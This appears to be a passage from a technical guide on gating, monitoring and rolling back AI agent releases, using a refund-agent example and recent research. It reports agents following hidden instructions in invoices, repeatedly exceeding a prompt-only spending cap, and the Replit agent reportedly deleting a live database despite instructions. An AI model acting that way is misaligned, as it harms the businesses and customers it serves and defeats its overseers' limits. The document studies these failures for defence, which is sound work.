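A fingerprint made from symptoms is also limited because different causes can produce the same symptoms. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu et al., 2026) describes an AI agent that investigates outages at Meta. In one group of incidents, servers rejected requests and programs kept shutting down. The cause could be a fault in another service, unusual traffic, a software change or an incompatible request. Engineers could reuse the tests that distinguished these causes, but they couldn't assume that a new incident had the same cause as an earlier one.

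Diviner reduces each postmortem to a failure signature, a summary of the incident's scope, symptoms, relevant change, cause, distinguishing evidence and remedy. It searches these signatures instead of whole postmortems, which mix what responders knew at the time with what they learned later and can bias an investigation towards the previous cause. For the wrong-account incident, the signature might say that after name search was added, the agent opened the wrong account because two customers shared a name, that the order number shows which account is right, and that a separate check now requires the order number.

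Diviner indexes each incident's context, symptoms, cause and remedy separately, so a search on symptoms can find incidents with different causes, and a long narrative can't dominate the results. It then uses facts such as the affected service and the type of failure to filter or reorder the matches. The agent must treat each match as a hypothesis and confirm it with current evidence before using it in a conclusion. If a query times out, the agent must not treat the missing result as proof that a symptom is absent.

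Across scored investigations, Diviner found the exact cause in 45% of cases and pointed in a useful direction in 60%. Ghosh and colleagues also found that the full system identified the exact cause more often than a plain agent using the same model, by 11 percentage points. Because they tested the system as a whole, that comparison doesn't show how much the signatures contributed. Diviner also investigates failures that have already begun, so its results provide little evidence of how well signatures would predict future ones.

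The requirement to confirm a match still carries over well to a release gate. The evidence would come from the new version's configuration, permissions and tests instead of a live outage. For each candidate incident, the company lists the conditions without which the failure would not have happened, then marks each one as present, absent or unknown in the new release:

- If all the conditions are present, the incident applies.
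- If any condition is absent, the incident does not apply.
- If none is absent but some are unknown, the company treats the incident as applicable until someone finds out.

The wording of the conditions affects which releases they match. "The agent issues vouchers" would miss releases that issue only refunds, although an agent that can be talked into a large voucher can probably be talked into a large refund too. "The agent makes mistakes" would match every release. The company can test each condition by removing it and asking whether the failure could still have happened. If an agent could have made the same error with refunds, the voucher condition doesn't belong on the list.

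An incident record should list safeguards separately from the conditions that determine whether the incident applies to a new release. If "no spending limit" counted as a condition, a company could add any limit, however weak, and claim the incident no longer applied. It is safer to decide first whether the incident applies, then check the record for evidence on the proposed safeguard.

### When a language model fills in the fields

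Turning old postmortems into conditions is slow, so a company may use a language model to do it. A fixed rule would then depend on a model that can produce different outputs from the same input.

The company can limit the problem by separating extraction from the decision. It keeps the model version and the instructions fixed, runs the extraction once, and stores each answer with the sentence that supports it. A person can correct an answer, and the log keeps both answers with a name, date and reason. The gate uses the stored answers and never calls the model, so anyone can reproduce the decision even if the model's supplier has withdrawn that version. If the company changes the model, it should run the old incidents through the new one and review every field that differs.

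Having several models vote may not be an adequate substitute for asking a person. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) used three language models to independently sort 6,639 incidents into 20 categories, with an "out of scope" option for incidents that fit none. That option is worth copying because a model that must choose a category will produce false matches. RiskLens assigned a value to every feature of 755 later products, but Tang and colleagues note that a complete set of values is not necessarily accurate.

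Agreement between models isn't proof of accuracy either. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) compared unanimous model labels with those of a person who had not seen them, on the fairly simple question of whether an incident involved someone relying too much on AI. The labels matched in 78 of 100 cases, when chance alone would have produced about 53 matches. Mengesha and colleagues compared one model's readings of incidents with people's, and they caution that a single run of a single model cannot show whether the agreement would hold for another run or another model.

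A person should therefore check at least the fields that could change the gate's decision. Changing "present" to "absent" can let a release through, so the person who makes that correction should not be the one trying to ship the release.

### The five nearest incidents to the refund release

The version of the support agent under review can issue refunds. It decides the amount from the conversation, reads receipts that customers attach, and can resend a payment request if the payment service doesn't respond. The proposed safeguard is a prompt instruction never to refund more than $50. The agent has never issued a refund, so the three most similar payouts in the company's incident record were made by the company's other agents.

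| Past incident | Conditions that caused it | Present in the refund version? | Remedy and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A voucher agent gave a customer $400 after the customer falsely claimed that a manager had approved it | The agent sets the amount; it cannot verify what customers claim | Yes | A prompt limiting vouchers to $50; the failure recurred twice |
| A delivery-claims agent paid the same claim twice | The payment service can be slow to respond; the agent can send the request again | Yes | Payment software rejects a repeated claim number; held |
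| A supplier-payments agent followed a hidden instruction in an invoice and paid a fraudster | The agent reads documents from outsiders; it can pay without approval | Yes | Staff approve each payment to a new account; held |
| The support agent opened the wrong customer's account | The agent can search by name; customers share names | Yes | The order number must also match; held |
| An old chatbot told customers that they had 60 days to claim a refund, when the policy allowed 30 | The chatbot's prompt contained an outdated copy of the policy | No | Staff corrected the prompt; held |

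The first four incidents apply. The wrong-account incident counts as a near miss for this purpose, because the agent could not move money at the time.

The chatbot incident is a good test of the matching methods because the new version lacks the fault that caused it, even though it looks like the best match of the five. The support agent reads the current policy, and separate software checks the purchase date before any refund goes through. Text similarity would probably still rank the incident near the top, because its description is full of words such as "refund", "customer" and "policy". It would also do well on RiskLens's original eight features, since both systems use a language model to answer customers' questions in a chat window. The supplier-payments incident shares few of these words or features, but a customer could hide an instruction in a receipt just as the fraudster hid one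 in an invoice.

An engineer has to confirm those two facts, because the answer would change without them. If the refund version relied on an old policy in its prompt, it could misstate the rules, as Air Canada's chatbot did in the case that *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses, and then pay refunds based on the mistake. The company should also keep using the chatbot incident to test the agent's answers, even though it is not a precedent for this release.

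With only 40 incidents, the company can check the 35 outside the nearest five by hand, and in this example none of them applies. Once it adds thousands of incidents from public collections, it has to rank them, and an applicable incident may fall below the cut-off and go unchecked.

For the four incidents that apply, the company still has to find out whether the old remedies cover the new version. The order-number check worked when the agent opened accounts, but if the refund tool looks up customers differently, that isn't evidence that refunds will reach the right person. The check for repeated claim numbers is part of the delivery-claims system, so it won't cover refunds until someone builds an equivalent.

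The voucher incident is the most relevant to the proposed safeguard. The company responded to the first wrongful voucher by adding a $50 limit to the prompt, and the agent then exceeded that limit twice. The refund version would rely on the same kind of instruction. Kumar and colleagues describe a similar failure in the Replit case, where the coding agent reportedly deleted the live database despite repeated instructions not to make changes. Neither case shows how often such instructions fail, because people don't file incident reports when an agent obeys. But the company cannot claim that the spending-limit prompt has worked, because the same failure happened again with the prompt in place.

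## Writing the rule that allows or blocks a release

The refund company now knows that four past incidents apply to its proposal, and that an earlier agent twice exceeded a spending limit that existed only in its prompt. It needs a rule for deciding, from findings like these, whether to allow the release. It should write the rule before the proposal arrives, because a team eager to ship will tend to favour a rule that lets it do so.

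### Inputs, conditions and order

A rule takes inputs that two people would fill in the same way. For the refund agent, these are the new version's tools and permissions, the past incidents that apply, the safeguard against each incident and the evidence that it works, and the number of comparable releases that have run without an incident. Each condition in the rule checks one or two of these inputs and leads to a decision.

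Bhardwaj gives a simple rule of this form, which uses test results but no incidents:

| Decision | Condition |
|---|---|
| Deploy | The test suite passes and coverage reaches a set minimum |
| Block | The test suite fails |
| Manual review | The result is inconclusive, or coverage is below the minimum |

Coverage measures how much of the agent's behaviour the tests exercised, including its tools and the paths it can take through a task. If coverage is low, a person has to look at the release even if every test passed.

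A release that fails its tests and also has low coverage qualifies for both "block" and "manual review". Checking the conditions from the top gives "block", but a programmer who checked coverage first would get "manual review". A rule therefore needs to specify the order of its conditions, normally with the strictest decision first.

Connecting the tool to the release software needs the same care. Bhardwaj's tool returns 0 for deploy, 1 for block and 2 for manual review. Release software normally stops at anything other than 0, but if a team sets it to treat 2 as a warning, releases with inconclusive results could go out without the review that the rule requires.

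Bhardwaj's rule has no way to allow a limited release. Srivastava offers five decisions:

- **Deploy:** the system runs within its stated limits.
- **Restrict:** it runs under tighter conditions while evidence is incomplete.
- **Escalate:** someone with more authority has to decide.
- **Remediate:** developers fix a fault and retest independently.
- **Stop:** the developer withdraws the system or one of its capabilities.

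Eight rules govern the first two. Among other things, they require a named person to authorise the release until a set date, and they count a safeguard only if there is evidence that it works. The rules check only the record, as Srivastava warns, so a release can satisfy all eight and still be unsafe if the tests behind the record were poor. Nobody has yet tested whether the rules would block the releases that experts consider unsupported without also blocking many that experts would approve.

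The refund company could write its own rule like this, with the first condition that holds deciding the outcome:

| Order | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An applicable incident recurred despite the same safeguard | Block |
| 2 | No past incident applies, or an applicable one has no tested safeguard in the new version | Hold for review |
| 3 | Fewer than 100 comparable releases have run without an incident | Restrict |
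| 4 | None of the above | Deploy |

Row 2 has to come before row 3. A release unlike anything on record will rarely have 100 comparable predecessors, so if the rows were reversed, the company would restrict it automatically and nobody would examine it. Row 2 also treats an empty list of matches as missing evidence, because the release may cause a failure that is not in the record.

Row 1 depends on what counts as the same safeguard. The company should compare how the safeguards work. A prompt instruction works only if the model obeys it, so a reworded instruction with the same purpose is the same safeguard. If the rule required identical wording, a team could pass by rephrasing the prompt. If it covered any $50 limit, it would also block a limit that the payment software enforces, which works quite differently. Similarly, Srivastava gives credit for a limit on an agent's authority only if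 something outside the model enforces it.

For each decision, the log should record the row that produced it, the incident or count that triggered the row, the version of the rule and the date. An entry such as "Block: row 1, voucher incident" shows the team what to fix and lets an auditor repeat the decision.

### How a good average hides a dangerous weakness

The company's rule is conjunctive, which means a release has to satisfy every condition. A compensatory score instead adds the results together, so a strong result on one condition can make up for a weak result on another.

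Suppose the refund agent gets these results in testing:

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Answers policy questions correctly | 0.98 |
| Selects the right customer | 0.99 |
| Calculates the right amount | 0.97 |
| Ignores instructions hidden in receipts | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.85 |

If the pass mark for the average were 0.80, the company would release an agent that follows more than half of the hidden instructions it meets. A conjunctive rule requiring at least 0.90 on each measure would block the release.

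*Operational AI Deployment Assurance* (Alsayed, 2026) uses a compensatory score, a weighted sum of four measures of fairness and stability. One measure is the gap between groups in how often the system misses a true match. With equal weights, a facial recognition system with a gap of 40 percentage points and a value of 0.02 on each of the other three measures would score 0.885 out of 1. Alsayed sets the weights by judgement and intends the score to inform people's decisions, not to replace them.

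*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) compared the two designs on single actions by a coding agent. The score came from a worked example in a software vendor's documentation, which adds three weighted probabilities and quarantines a message if the total reaches 0.6. Attempts to obtain someone's password have a weight of 0.45, so a message that is 85% likely to be one gets only 0.38 from that hazard. Even at 100% the hazard would add 0.45, so it can never trigger quarantine alone.

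Zabolotnii wrote 87 harmful actions and 87 harmless ones. With the vendor's settings, the score allowed 56 of the 63 actions that the agent should never have taken and all 24 that needed a person's approval. The conjunctive rule allowed none of the 87 harmful actions and wrongly refused two harmless ones. However, Zabolotnii had used the same cases to improve the rule's detectors.

The score did just as well once Zabolotnii lowered its threshold. With on/off signals, the two designs make the same decisions whenever the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, because any single hazard then triggers a refusal. Neither design can make up for a missing detector. When an AI model that had not seen the detectors wrote new cases, both rules allowed the same 35 of 79 harmful actions.

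Each condition added to a conjunctive rule, which requires every condition to pass, is another chance to block a harmless release. If ten independent conditions each wrongly fail 2% of safe releases, together they block about 18%. The company can measure the real figure only by replaying the rule on past cases. A sensible compromise is to give each dangerous failure its own condition and average only the measures where a trade-off is acceptable, such as tone and speed.

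### How much clean history is enough

Row 3 asks for 100 comparable releases without an incident. If each release has the same chance p of causing one, the chance of n clean releases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, as in the earlier test of a remedy. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the incident rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 30 clean releases, the bound is therefore about 10%. The true rate may be much lower, even zero, but the clean run alone cannot rule out a rate just under 10%.

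| Clean releases | Upper bound on the incident rate | Time at one release a week |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 10 weeks |
| 30 | 9.5% | 7 months |
| 100 | 3% | 23 months |
| 300 | 1% | Nearly 6 years |

By choosing 100, the company therefore accepts an incident rate of up to 3% per release. Whether this is reasonable depends on how bad an incident could be, so the company should choose the acceptable rate first and calculate the number from it. Srivastava likewise requires the limit to be set before testing. In the framework's invented example, all 25 attempts to force an oversized refund fail, but the upper bound on the attempts' success rate is still 13.7% (from a slightly stricter formula). This exceeds the preset limit of 10%, so the claim that the safeguard works remains unresolved.

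The bound also assumes, among other things, that the releases are alike in the ways that matter. A hundred versions of an agent that only answered questions are not evidence about one that pays out money. Srivastava suggests judging how much old evidence still applies after a change by the size of the change and how much the evidence depends on the changed part. A major change to something critical invalidates the evidence, while a small fix requires only a review. But many small fixes can add up to a different system, so the company also needs a limit on their total.

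The releases should be independent too. Successive versions share most of their code, so a flaw that only an unusual request can trigger may go unnoticed in all of them.

The bound also holds only if the company detects every incident. If it detects only half, the bound doubles, and the true rate could be nearly 20% even after 30 releases with no detected incidents. This is a realistic worry because no alert fired in about half of the incidents that Bajaj collected.

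Finally, the company has to choose in advance where the count starts. If it starts just after the latest incident, the run will have no incidents, whatever the true rate is. With one incident among the last 100 releases, the upper bound on the incident rate is about 4.7%, not the 3% that applies when there are none.

### Deciding the refund release

The first proposal relies on a prompt that instructs the agent never to refund more than $50. The voucher incident applies and recurred twice despite the same kind of instruction, so row 1 blocks the release and the company doesn't need to check the other rows.

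The team then submits a revised version with a safeguard for each applicable incident:

| Past incident | Safeguard in the revised version |
|---|---|
| Oversized voucher | Payment software rejects any refund above $50 and stops all refunds once they total $1,000 in a day |
| Claim paid twice | Payment software rejects a second refund for the same order |
| Hidden instruction in an invoice | Refunds go only to the card that paid for the order |
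| Wrong customer's account | The order number must match before the agent can issue a refund |

Testers try to force 300 bad refunds past each safeguard, and none goes through. This puts the upper bound on each safeguard's failure rate at about 1% per attempt, assuming the testers' tricks resemble the ones customers will use.

Row 1 no longer applies, because the payment software enforces the new cap whatever the model does. Row 2 doesn't apply either, because each of the four incidents has a tested safeguard. Row 3 applies, because the agent has never issued a refund and there are no comparable releases. The company therefore restricts the release to refunds of up to $50, within the daily total, for 90 days.

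The agent can still make mistakes within these limits, such as paying $40 to a customer who is owed nothing. The daily cap limits losses to $1,000 a day, but they could reach $90,000 over 90 days if nobody checked the refunds. Srivastava's example includes a daily report that compares attempted refunds with completed ones, and the company should have someone read a similar report.

At one release a week, the company would need almost two years to satisfy row 3. It could instead count refunds when deciding whether to raise the cap. If an audit of 3,000 refunds found no wrong payments, the upper bound on the rate of wrong payments would be 0.1%. That bound would apply only to the audited version, so the company would need new evidence after a major change.

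### Exceptions

The sales director may want the first version live for the holiday season anyway, so the company needs to decide in advance who can grant an exception. That person's targets shouldn't depend on the launch. Srivastava requires each exception to have a written reason, a named approver and an expiry date, and to leave the evidence unchanged. The company may accept the risk of a prompt-only limit, but its record must still show that such limits failed twice.

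A large developer can divide the roles further. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommended safeguards, the company's leadership could approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversaw leadership's decisions.

An exception should expire soon enough that people still remember the original decision when they have to make a new one. As an illustrative default, Srivastava allows at most 90 days for any authorisation in the highest-risk group. When an exception expires, the company should return to the rule's decision without waiting for someone to object.

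Exceptions also let the company see how releases the rule would have blocked turn out, which is hard to learn otherwise. If most exceptions to one row turn out well, that row may be too strict. But the sample is biased, because approvers presumably choose the safer-looking cases.

The company should control changes to the rule in a similar way. Otherwise, a team could edit a threshold instead of asking for an exception. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) describes agent software that can tighten its own safety policy automatically but needs a person's approval to loosen it. A company could likewise let any engineer add a condition but require senior approval to remove one.

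### Turning incidents into standing tests

With the payment cap in place, the company can turn the voucher incident into a test that it runs on every release. In the test, a simulated customer falsely claims that a manager approved a $400 payment, and the release passes only if the payment software blocks it.

Soni proposes three habits that make such tests more trustworthy. Developers write the test before the feature, so they cannot adjust the target to fit what they built. They rerun the whole suite after every change. They also build deliberately broken versions to confirm that each test can fail. In Soni's software, an agent can act only with a single-use permission from a central controller. A checker examined all 291 possible states of a simplified model and found no way for an agent to act without one. Soni then broke the model so that an agent could skip the permission, and the checker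 found the violation in four steps. The refund company could similarly remove the payment cap from a test copy and confirm that the voucher test then fails.

Over six more releases of Soni's software, the suite grew from 122 tests to 563 and the original safety guarantees held unchanged. But Soni wrote both the software and the tests, and the simplified models leave out the parts that learn. The result is evidence that a project can keep its old tests while adding features, though it doesn't show that the tests prevent incidents in use.

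Past failures can also become rules that act while the agent is running. In *FIRE*, Agarwal and Jain (2026) ran an agent twice on each of 87 command-line tasks and studied the failed attempts. They set aside failures where the agent lacked the skill or gave no warning sign, and grouped the rest by mechanism. For each group, they wrote a policy with a trigger and a response. In one failure, the agent opened the only copy of a damaged database and altered it, so a policy now refuses such commands until a full copy exists. Agarwal and Jain tested the policies on tasks where they should act and on similar tasks where they shouldn't, discarded those that did nothing or caused harm, and froze the rest.

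They then tested the frozen policies on 14 tasks, with two attempts at each task under each of five conditions:

| Condition | Successful attempts out of 28 |
|---|---|
| Policies based on past failures | 17 |
| No intervention | 11 |
| Generic advice at the moments when a policy would have acted | 10 |
| An instruction to verify the work before stopping | 11 |
| A request to reconsider the solution | 12 |

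The planned main comparison was between the policies and generic advice given at the same moments. The policies did better by 25 percentage points, but with so few tasks the 95% interval runs from 7 to 46 points, and the p-value of 0.061 is just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The tasks came from the set Agarwal and Jain used to develop the policies, so the experiment shows little about unfamiliar failures. It also measured whether the agent finished its tasks rather than safety. Agarwal and Jain co-founded the company that makes the underlying software.

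With the policies on, the agent took the intended corrective step in 22 of the 24 attempts where software could check for it, but only 12 of those 22 succeeded. A standing test that checks whether the agent followed the right procedure can therefore pass when the outcome is wrong. The voucher test should check whether any money left the account. Most of the policies are instructions that the model can fail to follow, as apparently happened in the other two attempts, so the company should not rely on them alone to protect payments.

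### The case for fixed rules and the case against

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) compares specific rules with a more flexible approach to regulation. Specific rules are easier for outsiders to scrutinise, and a regulator can enforce them consistently. Both advantages also apply to a company's own gate. Two teams with the same record get the same decision, and an auditor can check it without asking anyone to explain their reasoning.

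A fixed rule also helps under deadline pressure. A rule to hold any release that an expert tester had doubts about would have stopped OpenAI's sycophantic update in 2025. It would also have delayed some harmless releases, and someone would have had to think of the rule in advance.

The main objection is that people start working to satisfy the rule and stop asking whether the system is safe. The refund team could ship 100 trivial updates in a month to satisfy row 3. The company can close that loophole by counting only releases that have handled a minimum number of refunds, but the team may find another. Measuring outcomes that are hard to fake also helps. In one of Soni's experiments, the gate accepted a change that raised a small model's accuracy from 20% to 70% and rejected one that raised only the model's reported confidence.

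Fixed rules also miss context. Suppose the live version of the agent has a serious security hole, and the urgent repair falls under row 2 because nothing like it is on record. Holding the repair for review leaves the hole open. The company could allow a fast exception, but if people need exceptions every week, they are deciding case by case.

### Safety cases as an alternative

In energy, petrochemicals and transport, safety assurance traditionally meant following set design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics argued that this approach did not push developers to assess the safety of their systems as a whole. Safety cases emerged as an alternative. In a safety case, as Buhl and colleagues describe it, the developer uses evidence to argue that the system is safe enough for a particular use. Reviewers presume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them.

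Safety cases suit frontier AI in some ways, because the systems change quickly and experts don't agree on which precautions are enough. A regulator's list of rules could soon be out of date, and it would give developers little reason to do more than it requires. But safety cases can be long and technical, and weak ones sometimes pass because the review depends on judgement. Critics say they create a false sense of assurance. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

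In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. The company described full safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

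Buhl and colleagues explain that a developer can cite compliance with its own safety framework in a safety case, as long as it also argues that complying keeps the risk acceptable. A developer could cite compliance with a gate in the same way. In its safety case, the refund company would report that the revised version passed rows 1 and 2 and was released under the restrictions in row 3. The company would also have to justify the rule itself, including why a 3% incident rate is tolerable, why $1,000 a day is an acceptable loss, and how it knows that its search did not miss an incident that applies.

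## Setting the rules for rollback and for trying again

The refund agent is now live, with refunds capped at $50 each and $1,000 a day. If it starts paying people who are owed nothing, the company has to decide whether to switch off the refund tool. As with the release rule, the company should set the conditions for switching the tool off, and for turning it back on, before launch.

| What the rule fixes | In the refund example |
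|---|---|
| Signal | Refunds that an auditor finds the customer was not owed |
| Comparison group | Refunds that staff approve by hand, about 1% of which are wrong |
| Threshold | Five wrong payments in a block of 100 refunds |
| Waiting time | About three days, the time the agent takes to make 100 refunds; the tool goes off sooner if the fifth error comes sooner |
| Scope | The refund tool only; the agent goes on answering questions |
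| Version to restore | The last approved version without the refund tool |
| Second attempt | The repaired version handles 300 requests on trial without repeating the mistake |

The threshold depends on how often the company will check. If the agent is no worse than the staff, a block of 100 refunds has a 1.8% chance of containing four or more wrong payments. A 90-day pilot with 3,000 refunds has 30 of these blocks, so a threshold of four would switch off such an agent in about 43% of pilots. A threshold of five would do so in about 10%. But an agent that gets 5% of refunds wrong would stay below the higher threshold in any one block about 44% of the time, though in three blocks in a row only 8% of the time.

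The company should keep auditing the refunds that staff handle during the pilot. If the error rates for staff and the tool both rise in the same week, the cause is probably something other than the new version, perhaps a new kind of fraud, and switching the tool off may not fix the problem.

### How Meta's Service Health Checker works

Every code and configuration change to Meta's production systems has to pass a set of automatic checks as it goes out. KL, Korenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Making Deployments Safe at Meta*, describe the software that runs them, the Service Health Checker. A typical release goes like this:

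1. The team that owns a service defines a check. It names a measurement, such as the share of requests that fail, a threshold, and the phases of the release in which the check applies.
2. The change goes to a test environment that imitates live traffic, and then to a few live machines or one small region.
3. The checker watches those machines for a set period, which Meta calls the bake time.
4. It compares the measurement with a fixed limit, or with the same measurement on machines that have not received the change.
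5. If the check passes, the change goes to more machines and the checks run again. If it fails, most release systems restore the previous version, and some pause and call an engineer.

The rollback covers only the machines that were receiving the change, so it takes little effort. Comparing them with unchanged machines matters because traffic varies through the day and week. A busy Monday could look like a fault under a fixed limit, but in a comparison it affects both groups. Teams can also skip a check on the smallest groups, where a few unusual requests could trigger it by chance, and they can specify what happens if the measurement is missing.

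False alarms were the main operating problem. Engineers stopped investigating checks that fired too often, and each false alarm held up the releases queued behind it. Meta began labeling every result as a true or false alarm, using clues such as whether engineers tried the same change again after a rollback. It also let teams test a revised check on 30 days of past measurements. In a year the false positive rate fell from 12.1% to 2.7%, and two senior engineers who reviewed 500 random failures found that the figures were only slightly too low. Most teams had never changed the default checks, so improving the defaults was more effective than helping individual teams write better ones. But KL and colleagues do not report a comparable figure for harmful changes that got through, so it is unclear whether reducing false alarms caused the checks to miss more faults.

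The refund company could copy the procedure but not the default measurements, which include crashes, errors, and processor and memory load. An agent can pay the wrong person without producing an error, so the company has to get its signal from an audit.

### Comparing a gate before release with rollback after it

Even a reasonable threshold can miss every fault in a run. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* ran each arm of its robot experiment four times, with three damaged versions in each run.

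| | Gate before release | Rollback after release |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged versions caught in each run | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3, 0 |
| Action against undamaged versions | Rejected 22.5% on average | None |
| Average drop in performance when a damaged version arrived | None | 17.6% |

The gate earned its perfect score on an easy test, because the experimenters chose damage that lowered performance by at least 16% and the gate rejected anything more than 10% worse than the current version. Its rejection rate for undamaged versions is more informative. It rejected none in two of the runs, but 40% and 50% in the others. Some of those rejections may have been correct, because ordinary training can also make a version worse.

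In the run where rollback never triggered, the three drops were 9.5%, 6.0% and 13.4%, all within the rule's 15% limit. The experimenters later tried milder damage on the final versions from all four runs, and the rule never triggered when the loss stayed below 15%. Setting a rollback threshold therefore also means deciding how much loss to accept. The refund company accepts up to four wrong payments in every 100, or $200 at the cap.

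The robot rule could also miss a gradual decline, because it compared each result with the median of the last three, which would worsen too. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* avoids this by comparing the abilities developers want to protect with those of a fixed reference version, so that small losses add up to a visible one. The refund company should also keep a fixed reference, the staff's original 1%, even if the staff later get worse.

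### When past outcomes should choose the remedy

Rollback is one of several remedies. In the high-severity generative AI incidents that Chen and colleagues studied at Microsoft, engineers rolled back a software release in 8.9% of cases and a configuration change in 6.3%, for a total of 15.2%. Improvised fixes were more common, at 22.4%, and 19.7% of incidents cleared up on their own. Infrastructure problems, such as worn-out processors, caused 27.2% of the incidents, and an older version would have run on the same failing hardware. The data end in February 2024 and cover which remedies engineers chose, not which would have worked best.

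A company with good records could let past outcomes help with the choice. Dai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*, built software that does this for applications made of many small services. It evaluates each possible repair in four steps:

1. It estimates how many services the repair would disturb, how likely engineers are to be able to undo it, and how uncertain the result is. The second estimate comes from a model trained on logs of old rollbacks, labelled by whether each one succeeded in time.
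2. It rejects the repair if any of these three estimates is beyond its limit.
3. It finds the eight most similar past incidents and uses their outcomes, weighted by similarity, to predict whether the repair will work. This prediction counts for 60% of the repair's ranking.
4. It carries out the best remaining repair or passes the case to an engineer.

Dai and colleagues tested the software on a ticket-booking application with 41 services, into which they introduced 11 kinds of fault. Its rate of false repairs, which fail or make matters worse, was 11.2%, compared with 18.3% for a conventional runbook, which prescribes one repair for each kind of fault. But the software passed 36.5% of its decisions to people and the runbook passed none, so some of the improvement may come from acting less often. The software's rate rose to 15.8% without the similar incidents and to 20.1%, worse than the runbook's,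 without the limits in step 2. The past decisions also came from a simulated operator, and a real company's logs would have more gaps and fewer examples.

In one test case, a payment service had lost part of its network connection. The runbook called for a restart, which could have corrupted payments in progress. The software rejected the restart because it would have been too hard to undo. Instead, it closed the service's connections in an orderly way, and the fault cleared in 52 seconds.

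The company should rule out dangerous remedies first and use past outcomes only to choose among the rest. Choosing this way requires several comparable incidents with known results, so the six failure classes with a single incident should have a fixed default, such as switching the tool off. But cutting the agent off in the middle of a payment could leave the refund half-finished, so the company should refuse new refunds and let the payment software complete or cancel those already under way.

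### Locking the system after a rollback

After a rollback, a team under pressure may release a hurried fix, see it fail and roll back again. Automatic systems can get into the same loop. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, designed a rule to prevent it, for prediction models that lose accuracy as the world changes. The rule chooses among three responses:

- It retrains the model if a detector has found a change, at least 70% of the correct answers for the new training data are available, and accuracy has fallen by a set amount.
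- It alerts a person if there are signs of trouble but retraining doesn't meet all of those conditions.
- It rolls back if a retrained model performs badly in its canary release or the incoming data are corrupt.

In the canary release, the new model handles 20% of cases until 300 correct answers are known. It then handles all cases until another 600 are known, while the old model stays ready to take over.

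After a rollback, the system locks retraining for a period that depends on the cause. If the new model was bad, the system cannot retrain for the next 1,500 cases. An emergency override can end this lock early if accuracy collapses, the data are clean and enough correct answers are available. If the data were corrupt, the lock lasts up to 5,000 cases and has no override, because retraining on corrupt data would produce another bad model. It ends early once 200 cases in a row are clean. Using a single long lock for both causes could leave the system unable to respond to real changes in the world.

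The evidence for the two-lock design is mixed. In the planned test, neither the two-lock design nor a single long lock was active when the real change arrived, so the test could not distinguish them. Sadeghian and colleagues then built a new data stream to bring out the difference. In all 30 runs, the single lock was still on when the change came, while the two-lock design was free to respond. Average accuracy was 67.0% with two locks and 62.5% with one. This shows that the design can help, but not how often such conditions occur.

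Removing the canary, and rollback with it, also improved the overall result on 11 of 13 data streams when one retraining was penalized as much as one wrong prediction. Without the canary, the system retrained more often, and the benefit outweighed the added penalty. However, this scoring treats all errors as equally bad and fairly minor, so it poorly suits an agent that pays out money.

The refund company can base its rule for restoring the tool on what caused the wrong payments. If a database was sending out-of-date orders, the tool should stay off until the data are right, however good the agent is. If the new version was at fault, the team repairs it and runs it on real requests while staff make the payments. The tool may come back only after the agent has handled 300 requests without repeating the mistake, which takes about nine days at 33 requests a day. This puts the upper bound on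 that mistake's rate at about 1%, the same as the staff's overall error rate. The tool then returns with its original limits, even if the company had raised the cap in the meantime.

### When the rollback itself fails

A rollback can fail partway, and the log may then show that the old version is back while the new one is still running. In *Audit-First Rollback Semantics for Safety-Critical Deployment Pipelines*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) propose two precautions. Before the new version goes live, the release software prepares the steps for restoring the old one and sets a deadline for approving or withdrawing the new one. If something fails, the software restores the old version before logging the result. If it cannot restore the old version, it logs that failure so that a person knows to step in.

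Qin and colleagues caused 600 failures each in this design and in one that left the new version running. The log matched the running version in all 600 cases with this design, and in 200 with the other. The guarantee doesn't cover a crash of the whole machine between the restoration and the log entry. After switching off the refund tool, the company should therefore attempt a small test refund and confirm that the payment software refuses it.

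### What a rollback cannot undo

A rollback restores software, but the new version's actions have already changed things elsewhere.

| Effect | What remains after the rollback | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | The money is in the customer's account | Ask for it back or write it off |
| Messages | The customer may have relied on a promised refund | Send a correction, and honour the promise if the customer acted on it |
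| Changed data | Orders are still marked as refunded, and the restored version reads those records | Correct them from a log of every change the agent made |
| Other systems | A stock forecast has adjusted to returns that never happened | Correct its data and run it again |

The old version may no longer suit its environment. The paper on the robot experiment notes that a restored skill depends on an environment that may have changed since the skill was trained. Similarly, a restored support agent could apply last month's refund policy. The company should run its current tests on the version it plans to restore, and repeat them whenever the policy or a connected system changes.

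The company can also make some actions reversible by delaying them. If the payment software held each refund for a day before sending the money, an auditor could cancel a wrong one. Customers would wait a day longer, and the company would have to tell them so. If it instead told them "your refund has been sent" and an auditor then cancelled the refund, it would have to correct that message too.

### Waymo's freeway pause

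On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) restricted Waymo's permit. A DMV spokesperson quoted in Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026) said the order barred Waymo from "operating or testing its driverless vehicles on all California freeways". Three of the company's cars had entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, and a separate incident had involved highway patrol vehicles, according to Technopolis News's *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). Waymo stopped its driverless freeway rides that month but kept its cars running on city streets.

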